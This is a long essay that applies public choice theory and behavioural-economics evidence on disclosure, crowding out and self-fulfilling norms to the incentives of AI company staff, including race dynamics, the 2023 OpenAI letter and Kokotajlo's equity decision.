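The two uses are hard to keep apart because a theory published to help citizens choose a constitution also reaches the officials it describes. In AI, some of the people whom the rules would bind also help to write them, as Anthropic's policy staff do, since the company gave members of Congress a draft bill. Some in the field also rejected the restriction. In *Politics, Ideology, and the Power of Public Choice*, an article in the same symposium, Lee (1988) identified the theory's major strength as the assumption that private interests are people's main motive in every setting. An official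 could reasonably read this claim about what people are like as a description of her colleagues.

Later scholars have found the 1988 article's concern for confidence in government inconsistent with Buchanan's earlier work. They found the same inconsistency within his 1979 writing and concluded that it might even be a strength of his scholarship. The distinction between choosing rules and judging players could be sound even if Buchanan didn't always observe it.

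### Does predicting selfishness permit it?

Defenders of public choice usually reply that predicting selfish behaviour is different from recommending it. A police chief, for example, can forecast burglaries without condoning them. Econlib's *Optimism and Ethics in the Calculus of Consent* dismisses the charge that the theory advises people to behave selfishly.

Pincione (2004), in *Should Law Professors Teach Public Choice Theory?*, considers the worry that law students who learn that judges decide cases to win fame or promotion might do the same if they become judges. He finds this doubtful, arguing that students can learn how selfish officials behave without adopting their goals, and might come to detest those goals. He argues that a public-spirited legislator with this training would be better at designing institutions that keep wicked people from doing harm. He also thinks that a person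 who refuses to cooperate may be an altruist who has worked out that her contribution would achieve nothing.

People can expect bad behaviour and still condemn it, as Pincione rightly says, but the moral-hazard argument requires only that they tend to condemn it less. A burglar faces prison whatever the police chief forecasts. Many duties in public roles, however, are enforced by little except other people's disappointment, and it is hard to be disappointed by something one fully expected. When a minister's friend wins a contract, for example, the question "what did you expect?" often ends the discussion.

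Art Carden, an economist who defends public choice, supplies some evidence for this. Writing for Econlib, he acknowledges the objection that assuming people vote selfishly might make them do so. He answers that the theory has made him less cynical, because it explains bad policy as the work of good people with bad incentives. He now finds lobbying easier to tolerate, and says that "the problem is the institutions, not the people operating within them." This is a generous view, and Carden wants reformers to change the rules instead of replacing one set of politicians with another. But he also blames lobbyists less than he used to. Kelman's side would predict that effect, though one economist's experience doesn't establish that it happens generally.

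### What advisers do after a warning

The closest experimental evidence concerns advisers who must disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure gives clients reason to expect some selfishness, and researchers can measure whether advisers then behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers do behave worse after disclosure.

Cain describes the main experiment in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Of the 147 students who took part, some estimated the value of the coins in six jars and the others advised them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others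 earned more when it was too high, and for about half of these, this incentive was disclosed to the estimator in a note in large bold type.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
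| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated. Estimators who saw the disclosure marked the advice down by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4, so their errors grew. Their earnings fell, but the drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

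Students tended to guess too low in this experiment, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers kept the same partner for four rounds and wrote out any disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when they didn't disclose it and $255,394 when they did. Among advisers who gained from accuracy, disclosure made almost no difference ($204,331 without it and $204,640 with it), so the act of writing a statement about one's pay doesn't by itself explain why advisers with a conflict suggested higher prices when they disclosed it.

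Cain offers two explanations for the exaggeration, both examined in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty because the client has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the client to discount their advice, so they raise the number to compensate. Only moral licensing supports the moral-hazard objection, so not all of the rise from $3.32 to $7.10 can count in its favour. Strategic exaggeration could still matter for AI warnings. If readers halve every risk that a company reports, a company that believes the risk is 10 percent has a reason to report 20.

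The coin and house experiments also leave out expected blame, which the objection mostly relies on. Participants knew each other only by code, so an adviser who exaggerated had little blame to fear with or without the note, and the results bear on guilt instead. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* comes closer to testing expected blame. It found that concern for reputation curbs self-serving advice, but that disclosure leads people to expect such advice, and the advice then gets worse. It also reviews laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public, which have a mixed record. In states with such laws, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more.

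In a series of experiments by Sah (2019), *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, however, disclosure sometimes made advice less biased. It reminded advisers of whatever norm they thought applied. Ordinary participants playing financial advisers tended to become more biased, because they took self-interest to be normal in finance, while those playing medical advisers became less biased. Real financial and medical professionals also usually became less biased, since they are often trained to put clients first.

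Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with encouraging results are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That criticism seems to weaken studies of whether clients can spot bias more than it weakens Sah's finding about how professionals behave. Her explanation also accounts for the coin-jar results, since students playing a guessing game for money had no professional duty to remember.

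Disclosure might also change which conflicts people accept. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes an experiment in which some advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Most chose the conflict, which paid more, when it would stay secret, but far fewer did when they would have to disclose it. They evidently still expected the conflict to make them look bad, even though disclosing it would have warned the client.

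Disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the public if it makes people more likely to follow bad advice. In a study Sah reports, about 85 percent of conflicted advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries, whether or not they had to disclose their conflict. Disclosure therefore didn't make the advice worse, though there was little room for it to do so. But 81 percent of clients followed the bad advice with disclosure, compared with 52 percent without it, even though disclosure made them trust the advice less. They apparently felt awkward about depriving the adviser of a reward. In a later version, 84 percent complied when the adviser gave the warning and 52 percent when a third party did. A legislator meeting with a company's own expert might feel some of the same awkwardness.

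### Do AI company staff hold public roles?

Kelman, Brennan and Buchanan were writing about politics, and the experiments concern advisers. No one writing about AI seems to have made the moral-hazard argument in this form, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. The argument also depends on whether anyone at those companies has a public role that they could neglect.

A role isn't public just because its decisions affect the public. The driver of a petrol tanker could kill hundreds of people, and he owes them careful driving, but nobody expects him to decide on their behalf whether the country should use petrol. An engineer at OpenAI could say the same about AI. She is a private employee whom no voter or minister appointed, and her contract obliges her to work for the company. She also lacks a public official's authority, so if she stops a release because she thinks the public would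 want her to, her manager can overrule her.

The companies, however, claim much more than a haulage firm does. They say they exist to benefit humanity, and they recruit staff and ask for the public's trust on that basis. Someone who accepts a job on those terms, and the respect that comes with it, has arguably taken on part of the duty. Leaders make the claim most often and have the most power to act on it, so most of the duty should fall on them.

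Anthropic's directors come closest to holding a public role in law, because they have a duty to weigh the public benefit. The trustees who choose most of the board are in a similar position. A salesperson at the company hardly has a public role.

Safety staff are harder to classify. Their job resembles that of an auditor, who works for a private firm and is paid by the client but has a legal obligation to be unbiased. Auditing also shows how weak that obligation can become. Cain recounts that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from audits, often for the same clients, and that Arthur Andersen failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits at Enron. Safety researchers face fewer constraints than auditors did, because no professional body licenses them or can bar them from practice.

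This uncertainty makes Sah's 2019 finding relevant. If reminding people of their interests strengthens whichever norm they already have in mind, cynical commentary should do little harm to a safety researcher who thinks of herself as something like a doctor. It could do more harm to one who thinks of herself as a well-paid technology worker and has heard that everyone at her company is there for the money. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI staff.

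Simply telling AI developers and safety staff that they are humanity's guardians might not help either. *Deep Professionalism* (Sah, 2024) warns that a strong sense of professionalism can go with more unethical behaviour among doctors. A researcher who is sure of her own integrity may see no need for anyone to check her work.

### "Those are the incentives" and "someone else would build it"

Incentives may explain why a company skipped a test, but they excuse the decision only if they left people without a reasonable alternative. A bribe is also an incentive, and a judge who took a large bribe has no better defence than one who took a small bribe. Threats excuse more than temptations do. An employee who would lose her right to stay in the country if she lost her job has a better claim to leniency than a founder with $20 billion in shares, although the founder has far more money at stake.

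Companies can make a similar excuse by saying that competition forces them to pursue profit. The essay *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity* doesn't discuss AI developers, but it rejects the idea that companies can only be expected to act like psychopaths. It describes a company as capable of moral responsibility if it can find out what its actions cause, reason about whether they are wrong, and let that reasoning affect what it does. A company can build or dismantle the departments that do these things. A law that is harsher on known harm therefore gives a selfish company a reason to stop investigating, as the firm in Rabin's comparison does, and even to close the whole department that looks for harm. One of the essay's examples is Instagram's internal research on teenagers' mental health.

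More blame doesn't always produce better conduct, which is a problem for the moral-hazard objection. If journalists save their harshest criticism for the developer that publishes an alarming test result, its rivals learn not to run the test. The essay proposes penalising companies for harm whether or not they knew about it, and adding a further penalty if they failed to maintain ways of finding out. For AI, this would mean blaming a developer for failing to look for problems at least as much as for the problems it found.

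The prediction that "someone else would build it" may excuse very little, even when it is probably right. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent risk of killing a million people, and an engineer's refusal to work on it has a 1 percent chance of stopping it. Refusing would save 100 lives on average, even though she is 99 percent sure it would make no difference. If an equally capable replacement were certain, refusing would save nobody. But if she held a public role, she would still be responsible for her own conduct. A judge can't defend taking a bribe by proving that the next judge would have taken it too, because his duty was to decide the case honestly himself.

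People at AI companies often combine this excuse with the claim that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. The two are consistent only if the technology will arrive regardless but its safety depends on who builds it. In that case staff can't say their choices make no difference, because they justify working there by the difference they make. An employee who uses this defence should be able to name something she or her company does more carefully than the rival would.

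## Can the assumption make people more self-interested?

Assuming self-interest might change people's behaviour not only by reducing blame but also by leading them to copy the selfishness they think is normal around them. Rules written for selfish people may weaken the better motives of everyone else. An organisation that expects selfishness may also fill up with selfish people because others avoid it or leave, even if nobody in it becomes more selfish.

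Each of these would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin the bank by prompting customers to withdraw their money. The assumption of self-interest can be self-fulfilling only if people start out less selfish than it implies, because otherwise it is already true.

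### Acting as others expect

In *The norm of self-interest*, the social psychologist Dale Miller (2001) argues that people in Western cultures believe both that self-interest strongly influences behaviour and that it should. This norm leads them to talk and act as if they cared more about material gain than they do.

Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, explains how a norm of self-interest could sustain itself. Someone who would gladly contribute to a shared project holds back if she expects others not to contribute, both because contributing alone is pointless and because she doesn't want to look like a sucker. Others see this and lower their own expectations. The norm also affects how people explain themselves. Listeners usually find a selfish reason honest but wonder what someone who gives an unselfish one is hiding. People who want to help therefore look for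 a selfish reason they can offer, and may not help if they can't find one.

John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner saw this in charity appeals. People gave more when they received something like a candle in return, although they would never have bought it in a shop. Miller and his colleagues think the exchange let donors be generous without admitting it. According to Ylikoski, later studies confirmed the finding but offered other explanations. In one study, suggesting how much to give worked about as well as a gift, so donors may simply have taken the candle as a guide to how much to give. Ylikoski also points out that Miller's evidence comes mainly from American students, which leaves it unclear how strong the norm is elsewhere.

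A researcher at an AI company who wants to delay a release for the public's sake might say that the delay would protect the brand. Leo Gao described OpenAI staff winning support for safety work with commercial arguments, and some of them may have done so because they feared sounding naive. Their colleagues would hear only the commercial arguments and might conclude that nobody there cares about anything else.

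Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross changed only the name of a game to test how much people's behaviour depends on what a situation seems to call for. The game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some people played it as the "Wall Street Game" and others as the "Community Game". Among American students, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. People who knew the students had picked out likely cooperators and defectors, but these reputations didn't predict who cooperated. The name also mattered more than reputation among Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions.

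In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar difference between a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". But the difference disappeared when only one player had a choice, or when one player moved after seeing the other's move. If the name had made players care more about each other, the difference should have remained in those versions. The name seems instead to have changed what players expected each other to do. By the same logic, describing AI development as a ruthless business might make developers less cooperative mainly when they have to guess what their rivals are doing.

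### Can a theory make itself true?

The management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in 2005 that economists' theories can make people more selfish. In their account, managers design organisations around the theories, people come to treat selfishness as normal, and the language of economics shapes which options they notice.

Schwartz (2012), in *Crowding Out Morality*, uses factory work to illustrate the part about design. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that rewards and punishments control nearly everything people do. Schwartz replies that this looked true in modern factories because managers had broken jobs into tasks so tedious that workers had no reason left to do them except the wage. An observer could have correctly concluded that these workers worked only for money, but would have been wrong to assume the same of people in general. Schwartz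 stresses that somebody had to rebuild the workplace around the theory to make it true, because believing it wasn't enough.

The most disputed example is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing stock options. At first, its prices differed widely from market prices. The gap narrowed after traders in Chicago began using price sheets calculated from the formula and gained access to software that included it. In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, Felin and Foss (2008) argue that the formula succeeded because it captured the true value of options better than the alternatives did. In *How and Why Theories Matter*, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) reply that critics thought the formula's assumptions unrealistic from the start, and that it became much less accurate after the stock market crash of October 1987. But the crash also suggests that traders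 could keep prices close to a faulty theory only for a while, so it doesn't settle the argument.

Felin and Foss have a better objection. Economists have traditionally assumed that people are perfectly rational and fully informed as well as selfish. If a theory could become true just by dominating discussion, decades of economics teaching should have made people omniscient, but they haven't. Ferraro and colleagues answer that no belief can give people unlimited knowledge, but that people can choose whether to put profit ahead of other values. This answer is convincing, but it shows only that the self-interest assumption could be self-fulfilling, not that it has been.

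Ferraro and colleagues also list conditions for a theory to become self-fulfilling. The people it describes must know about it and be able to act on it, someone must change real arrangements to fit it, and its supporters must have the power to make those changes. AI companies could easily meet these conditions. Their staff have heard that everyone at the company is there for the money, they make many decisions that no rule covers, and employers and legislators can write rules that treat them as selfish.

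### Economics students

Economics courses are a good place to look for this effect because they teach the assumption explicitly. Buchter (2020), in *Promoting Social Norms via Microeconomics Teaching*, uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a rule because they believe that enough others follow it and that others expect them to follow it too. Buchter argues that standard microeconomics textbooks encourage both beliefs by presenting self-interest as a plausible description of how people behave and as a desirable way to behave. Some of the models in these textbooks would allow people to care about others, but the textbooks leave this out. Students who seem to have accepted the lesson then reinforce it among their classmates.

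On her account, the norm applies only in situations that people recognise as economic. A student might help a stranger carry a sofa and still bargain ruthlessly over rent. A researcher who thinks of release meetings as business might likewise worry about AI over dinner and approve a release the next morning.

Economics students often behave more selfishly than others. A 1993 study by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that economics students defected in 60 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 39 percent for other students. Ferraro and colleagues also cite a German experiment in which economics students were more willing than other students to recommend an expensive plumber to a film club if they received more money for doing so.

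Neither result shows that the courses caused the difference, since selfish students may be more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier tested this at a Swiss university, using students' donations to funds for needy fellow students. Business students gave less from the start of their studies, before their teachers could have changed them. Ferraro and colleagues accept that this is evidence of self-selection, though they find the link between business studies and selfishness troubling whatever its cause.

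Experiments that assign the teaching at random avoid the problem. In one of three studies reported in *Economics Education and Greed*, a short statement about the benefits of self-interest made greed seem more morally acceptable. John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee found in 2018 that a brief lesson assuming self-interest and strategic thinking made people play several games more selfishly. But these studies measured effects almost immediately, when participants may still have been doing what the lesson seemed to ask for.

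Samuel Bowles, an economist and a leading critic of the self-interest assumption, ran a longer test with Daniele Girardi and other colleagues. They measured students' generosity before and after four different microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those of students who took other subjects. They found no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or thought other people were. Together with Frey and Meier's result, this suggests that most of the lasting difference between economics students and others comes from who chooses economics. A reminder of self-interest can affect what people do in the next half-hour, but there is little evidence that a term of such reminders makes them more selfish in the long run.

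### Adding a penalty to a conscience

A stronger case against the assumption concerns the rules people base on it. Economists usually assume that a fine or a bonus leaves people's moral motives unchanged, so its effect simply adds to theirs. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles argues that this is often wrong. A law that treats everyone as selfish may weaken the motives that made some people behave well without it, an effect called crowding out. This wouldn't matter if everyone really were selfish, because they would have no better motives to lose.

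Suppose 100 safety incidents happen at an AI company in a year, and staff voluntarily report 60 of them. The company introduces a penalty for failing to report, which on its own would raise the number of reports to 90. But the penalty may also mean that duty no longer motivates some people to report, perhaps because they resent the threat or now decide by weighing the consequences for themselves.

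| Voluntary reports lost | Total reports | Change from the original 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | +30 |
| 24 | 66 | +6 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | −10 |

The penalty backfires once it removes more than 30 voluntary reports, which Bowles calls strong crowding out. Losing 24 may be more worrying, because nobody would notice the loss. The company would see reports rise from 60 to 66 and conclude that the penalty worked, without seeing that only 36 people still reported out of duty. If it later dropped the penalty and the lost motives did not return, reports would fall to 36.

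Bowles and Hwang (2007), in *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, show that an authority with a fixed target may need a larger penalty because of crowding out. Suppose the company wants 75 reports, and both the penalty's direct effect and crowding out grow in proportion to its size. A manager who ignored crowding out would expect half the original penalty to produce the extra 15 reports. But the original penalty adds only 6, so she would need one two and a half times as large. That would eliminate all 60 voluntary reports, and the company would have to compel all 75. However, if the authority also values people's satisfaction in doing the right thing, Bowles and Hwang find that it should use smaller incentives than it would if it ignored crowding out.

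Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala measured this kind of loss in an experiment that Bowles reanalyses. They asked 192 German students to contribute to a shared fund, and in some versions they paid the highest contributor a bonus.

| Average contribution | No bonus | Low bonus | High bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from selfish players | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Expected if generosity and the bonus add up | 37 | 42 | 62 |
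| Actual | 37 | 38 | 53 |

The high bonus raised contributions from 37 to 53. But without a bonus, the students had given 12 units more than selfish players would have, and with the high bonus the difference was only 3 units. Someone who saw only the results with the high bonus might think the students had been almost entirely selfish from the start. Similarly, legislators who regulate a company strictly may never find out how it would have behaved without the regulation.

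### Fines for late parents

The most famous evidence of crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten centres over twenty weeks. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. According to Schwartz, parents had been late about 25 percent of the time. At the centres with a fine, the rate nearly doubled, and it stayed high after they withdrew the fine in week 17.

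Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt, which is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late. Some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst penalty was less than $3. This would also explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended, since they now knew the centre was lenient. Schwartz objects that this explanation depends on nobody ever refraining from something just because it's wrong. But it requires only that some parents were weighing the penalty, so the experiment can't rule it out.

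Six centres is a small sample, and hardly anyone seems to have repeated the experiment with real parents and fines. A Swiss survey had a similar result. When Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they would accept a nuclear waste dump in their community, 51 percent said yes, but only 25 percent did when the question included a yearly payment worth about six weeks' average salary. However, the choice was hypothetical, so people lost nothing by saying no.

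Bowles doubts that fines themselves are the problem. He suspects that a much larger fine would have made Haifa's parents punctual, and he has designed one that might avoid crowding out. According to Brookings' *More virtuous than we think*, a review of his later book, the centre would first thank parents and explain that punctuality lets the teachers go home to their families. It would announce the names of late parents at a party and give their heavy fines to the Teacher of the Year. Parents with a good excuse would pay nothing. We can only guess whether this would work, but it shows how a penalty could make clear that lateness is wrong as well as expensive.

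### Control as a sign of distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people work less willingly for someone who doesn't trust them. In their 2006 experiment, one participant, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who had none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

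Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a low minimum than when she left them free. If they had all been selfish, a minimum would always have helped her, because they would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise. When the possible minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if she trusted them and about 12 if she imposed it. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23 when trusted and between 17 and 18 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, the difference nearly vanished, because the extra points that selfish agents were forced to give almost made up for what the others withheld. Most principals in the versions with lower minimums left agents free, and seem to have expected that control would make them give less.

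Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 participants in all. They confirmed that control makes some agents less generous, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld therefore found a real reaction but probably overestimated the loss it causes.

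How agents react to control also depends on why the principal uses it and whom it targets. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that agents minded control less when the principal was protecting what she already had, or when it was not aimed at a single agent. Safety inspections that cover every large developer should therefore cause less resentment than a manager monitoring one researcher she suspects.

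### When penalties help

Bowles's own examples include a penalty that strengthened cooperation. In two studies, Juan Camilo Cardenas had Colombian villagers play a game in which they decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. Each villager earned more by taking more, but heavy use hurt the group. Before facing any fine, villagers in both studies took 44 percent less than the amount that would have earned them the most individually.

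In the first study, Cardenas and his colleagues introduced a small fine for five groups. Villagers took less at first, but gradually took more until they behaved almost exactly as selfish people would. Nine other groups, which talked briefly and faced no fine, took slightly less than before. In the later study, however, a small fine cut villagers' use to 55 percent below the selfish level, even after allowing for the fine's effect on their earnings. Raising the fine made almost no further difference. Cardenas concluded that this was because the fine had reminded villagers that the forest was a shared resource.

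The same researcher got opposite results from similar people playing a similar game, so someone who cites only one of these studies can support either conclusion about fines.

Bowles and Hwang note that a penalty may also increase contributions from people who cooperate when others do, by convincing them that others will contribute too. In the reporting example, some teams may keep quiet about their incidents because they assume other teams are selfish and are hiding theirs. A penalty designed for selfish people could add more than its expected 30 reports if it persuaded these teams that others would report.

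### Who joins and who stays

An organisation's staff can also become more self-interested on average without anyone's motives changing. Suppose that 60 of an AI company's 100 researchers care mainly about safety and 40 mainly about money. Each year 10 percent of both groups leave, and the company replaces them in the same proportions. Then the company gets a reputation for caring only about profit, so 20 percent of the safety-minded researchers leave each year and only half of the new recruits are safety-minded. After five years, about 45 of the 100 would care mainly about safety, and the number would eventually settle at about 33. Critics who had called the staff mercenary from the beginning would seem to have been right, even though most of the researchers cared mainly about safety at the time.

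The closest evidence on recruitment comes from studies of government jobs. In Bangalore, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students roll a die and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to want a government job. In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that honest students were more likely to want one. Dishonest people seem to apply where they expect to profit from dishonesty. High salaries alone may be less of a problem. When Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues randomly varied the salaries advertised for public jobs in Mexico, higher salaries attracted more capable applicants who were no less public-spirited.

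Gao described a loss of worried recruits and staff at OpenAI that looks similar, but he attributed it to their fears about the technology and the stress of the job, not to the company's reputation for selfishness. Critics who want fewer people to work at AI companies would welcome the departures, but those who also want the remaining staff to object to dangerous releases may be driving away the people most likely to do so.

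### From parents and students to AI companies

Most of these experiments involved small sums, but AI researchers often have large sums at stake. An engineer who stands to lose $207,500 in unvested shares might not care about a $3 fine but might care very much about a threat to her job. A large enough penalty usually changes what people do, even if it also weakens their conscience. But it can't easily improve work that nobody can measure, such as how hard someone looks for a flaw. Legislators therefore have more reason to worry about crowding out in the search for problems than in the filing of required reports.

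The researchers' wealth could make crowding out weaker or stronger. Those who already think of their work as a commercial job may have little public spirit to lose. Others may have accepted lower pay than they could get elsewhere because they believe in the company's mission, and they might resent a rule that treats them as potential cheats.

Bankers resemble highly paid AI staff more closely than the subjects of most such studies do. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked employees of a large international bank to toss coins in private and report the results, paying them for winning tosses. Bankers who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58 percent of tosses, against 52 percent for those first asked about everyday life. Reminding them of their profession apparently made some of them cheat. But Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo later found no such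 effect among bankers elsewhere. The effect may depend more on a particular bank's culture than on banking itself, and the same could be true of AI companies.

Other evidence from workplaces is mostly anecdotal. When Boston replaced firefighters' unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001, ten times as many called in sick at Christmas and New Year as the year before. They took 13,431 sick days in the following year, up from 6,432. Bowles thinks many felt insulted, though without a comparison group it's hard to separate crowding out from an organised protest. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, recalled that General Electric's guards had provoked employees into stealing tools, and said his own company left its storerooms open as a sign of trust. His story is relevant here because it concerns engineers, but he was also praising his own management.

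Paid games are also imperfect evidence. *Self-interest as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2001) argues that paying participants for their performance pushes them to conform to an expectation that they will be rational and selfish. If so, the games may understate how generously people behave elsewhere. They might also understate crowding out, because the payments have already reminded every participant of money.

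A company can't feel guilty or insulted, so a fine on Anthropic affects conscience only through the people who make its decisions, and they may respond in opposite ways. Its lawyers might start weighing the cost of a safety test against the fine, while its safety staff gain a new argument for running the test. Crowding out can still happen in organisations. Bowles mentions a Norwegian policy that used fines to try to shorten hospital stays but apparently lengthened them. In England, a policy that relied on hospital managers' pride and shame shortened waiting times for treatment.

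A legislator can also fine companies for concealing incidents while protecting the employees who report them. This puts pressure on the companies without threatening the staff whose good will she needs. A company could still undo this by passing the threat on to its employees.

### Talking about a race

The closest argument about AI itself concerns rivalry between developers and between countries. In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. It could help start one by making governments and companies feel insecure, discouraging them from cooperating, and tempting them to cut corners on safety to keep up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended discussing AI as a shared project with common benefits.

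This is an argument about what developers assume about their rivals, and it can work even if every developer would prefer to be careful. Suppose that two companies are each deciding whether to spend six more months on safety tests. If both test, each values the result at 8. If both rush, each gets 3. A company that tests while its rival rushes gets nothing, and one that rushes while its rival tests gets 5. If p is the chance that the rival will test, a company should test when

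8p > 5p + 3(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. If each company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will test, both test. If talk of a race lowers that to 40 percent, both rush, and each then takes the other's haste as proof that the talk was right.

If rushing while the rival tests is worth 9 instead of 5, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush even if they trust each other completely. Neither race talk nor friendlier talk changes that. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice therefore matters most if developers would hold back as long as their rivals did. If developers would rush regardless, it would take an agreement with inspections and penalties to change what they do.

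It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour which case is real. OpenAI and Anthropic have both talked about competition and raced to release models, but they also had investors to satisfy and large computing bills to pay. They might have released models just as quickly if nobody had called AI development a race.

Later tests of the argument are scarce. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different short texts about AI competition, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and cooperate with its rival to avoid an arms race. Most groups supported the two policies about equally. Only those who had read about the dangers of an arms race clearly preferred cooperation. This is some evidence that how people talk about a race affects which policies the public supports. But the experiment tested a warning about racing,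 not a call to win, and no comparable experiment seems to have tested the executives and officials who would decide whether to race.

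## How staff of AI companies respond to money and other incentives

Some employees of AI companies have made choices that put far more money at risk than any student gives up in a paid game. Suppose a researcher resigns and forfeits $2 million in shares. Leaving must have been worth at least that much to her, once her other job offers are counted. Let F be the value of the shares she forfeits, D how much more her next job pays than her current one (leaving those shares aside), and L what leaving is worth to her for every other reason. She leaves if

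L > F − D

If a rival company pays her $1.5 million to make up for the lost shares, L only has to be above $500,000. If she joins a charity that pays her $1 million less over the same years, L has to be above $3 million.

L may be large because she thinks her employer is reckless, or for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as exhaustion or a wish to live near her parents. F is her own estimate, so if she thinks her $2 million in shares has an even chance of becoming worthless, she expects to give up only $1 million. Giving up $2 million is also a much smaller sacrifice for someone who has another $40 million.

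Staying reveals much less than leaving does. A researcher who stays rather than give up $2 million has shown only that leaving is worth less than that to her. She might have given up $1.9 million to leave, or she might love the work. She might also think the company is reckless and stay because she hopes to make it less so. The more money staff would lose by leaving, the less their decision to stay reveals.

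### The letter to OpenAI's board

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 738 of the company's roughly 770 employees (96 percent) signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs.

They had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed.

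Staff also had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, many employees admired Altman, and others feared losing years of work. Pressure from colleagues probably grew with each signature, since a missing name is easy to notice once 600 people have signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired the following year, has said he refused to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. The share sale alone can't explain his signature, because he could have protected the sale by voting to keep Altman three days earlier.

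All these explanations predict that nearly everyone would sign, so the 96 percent doesn't help choose between them. It would be more useful to know whether employees with large holdings signed sooner than newcomers with none, but no such comparison seems to be public. Signing also required little sacrifice, since Altman was back within five days and nobody had to carry out the threat.

A legislator planning for the worst case can draw a firmer conclusion, that directors without financial interests still depend on people who have them. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the independent directors owned no shares, but the board still needed employees who did own shares and who could leave together.

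### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He then had to decide whether to sign an exit agreement. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted on Simon Willison's software blog, wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

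Kokotajlo refused. He said the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and newspapers later put it at about $1.7 million.

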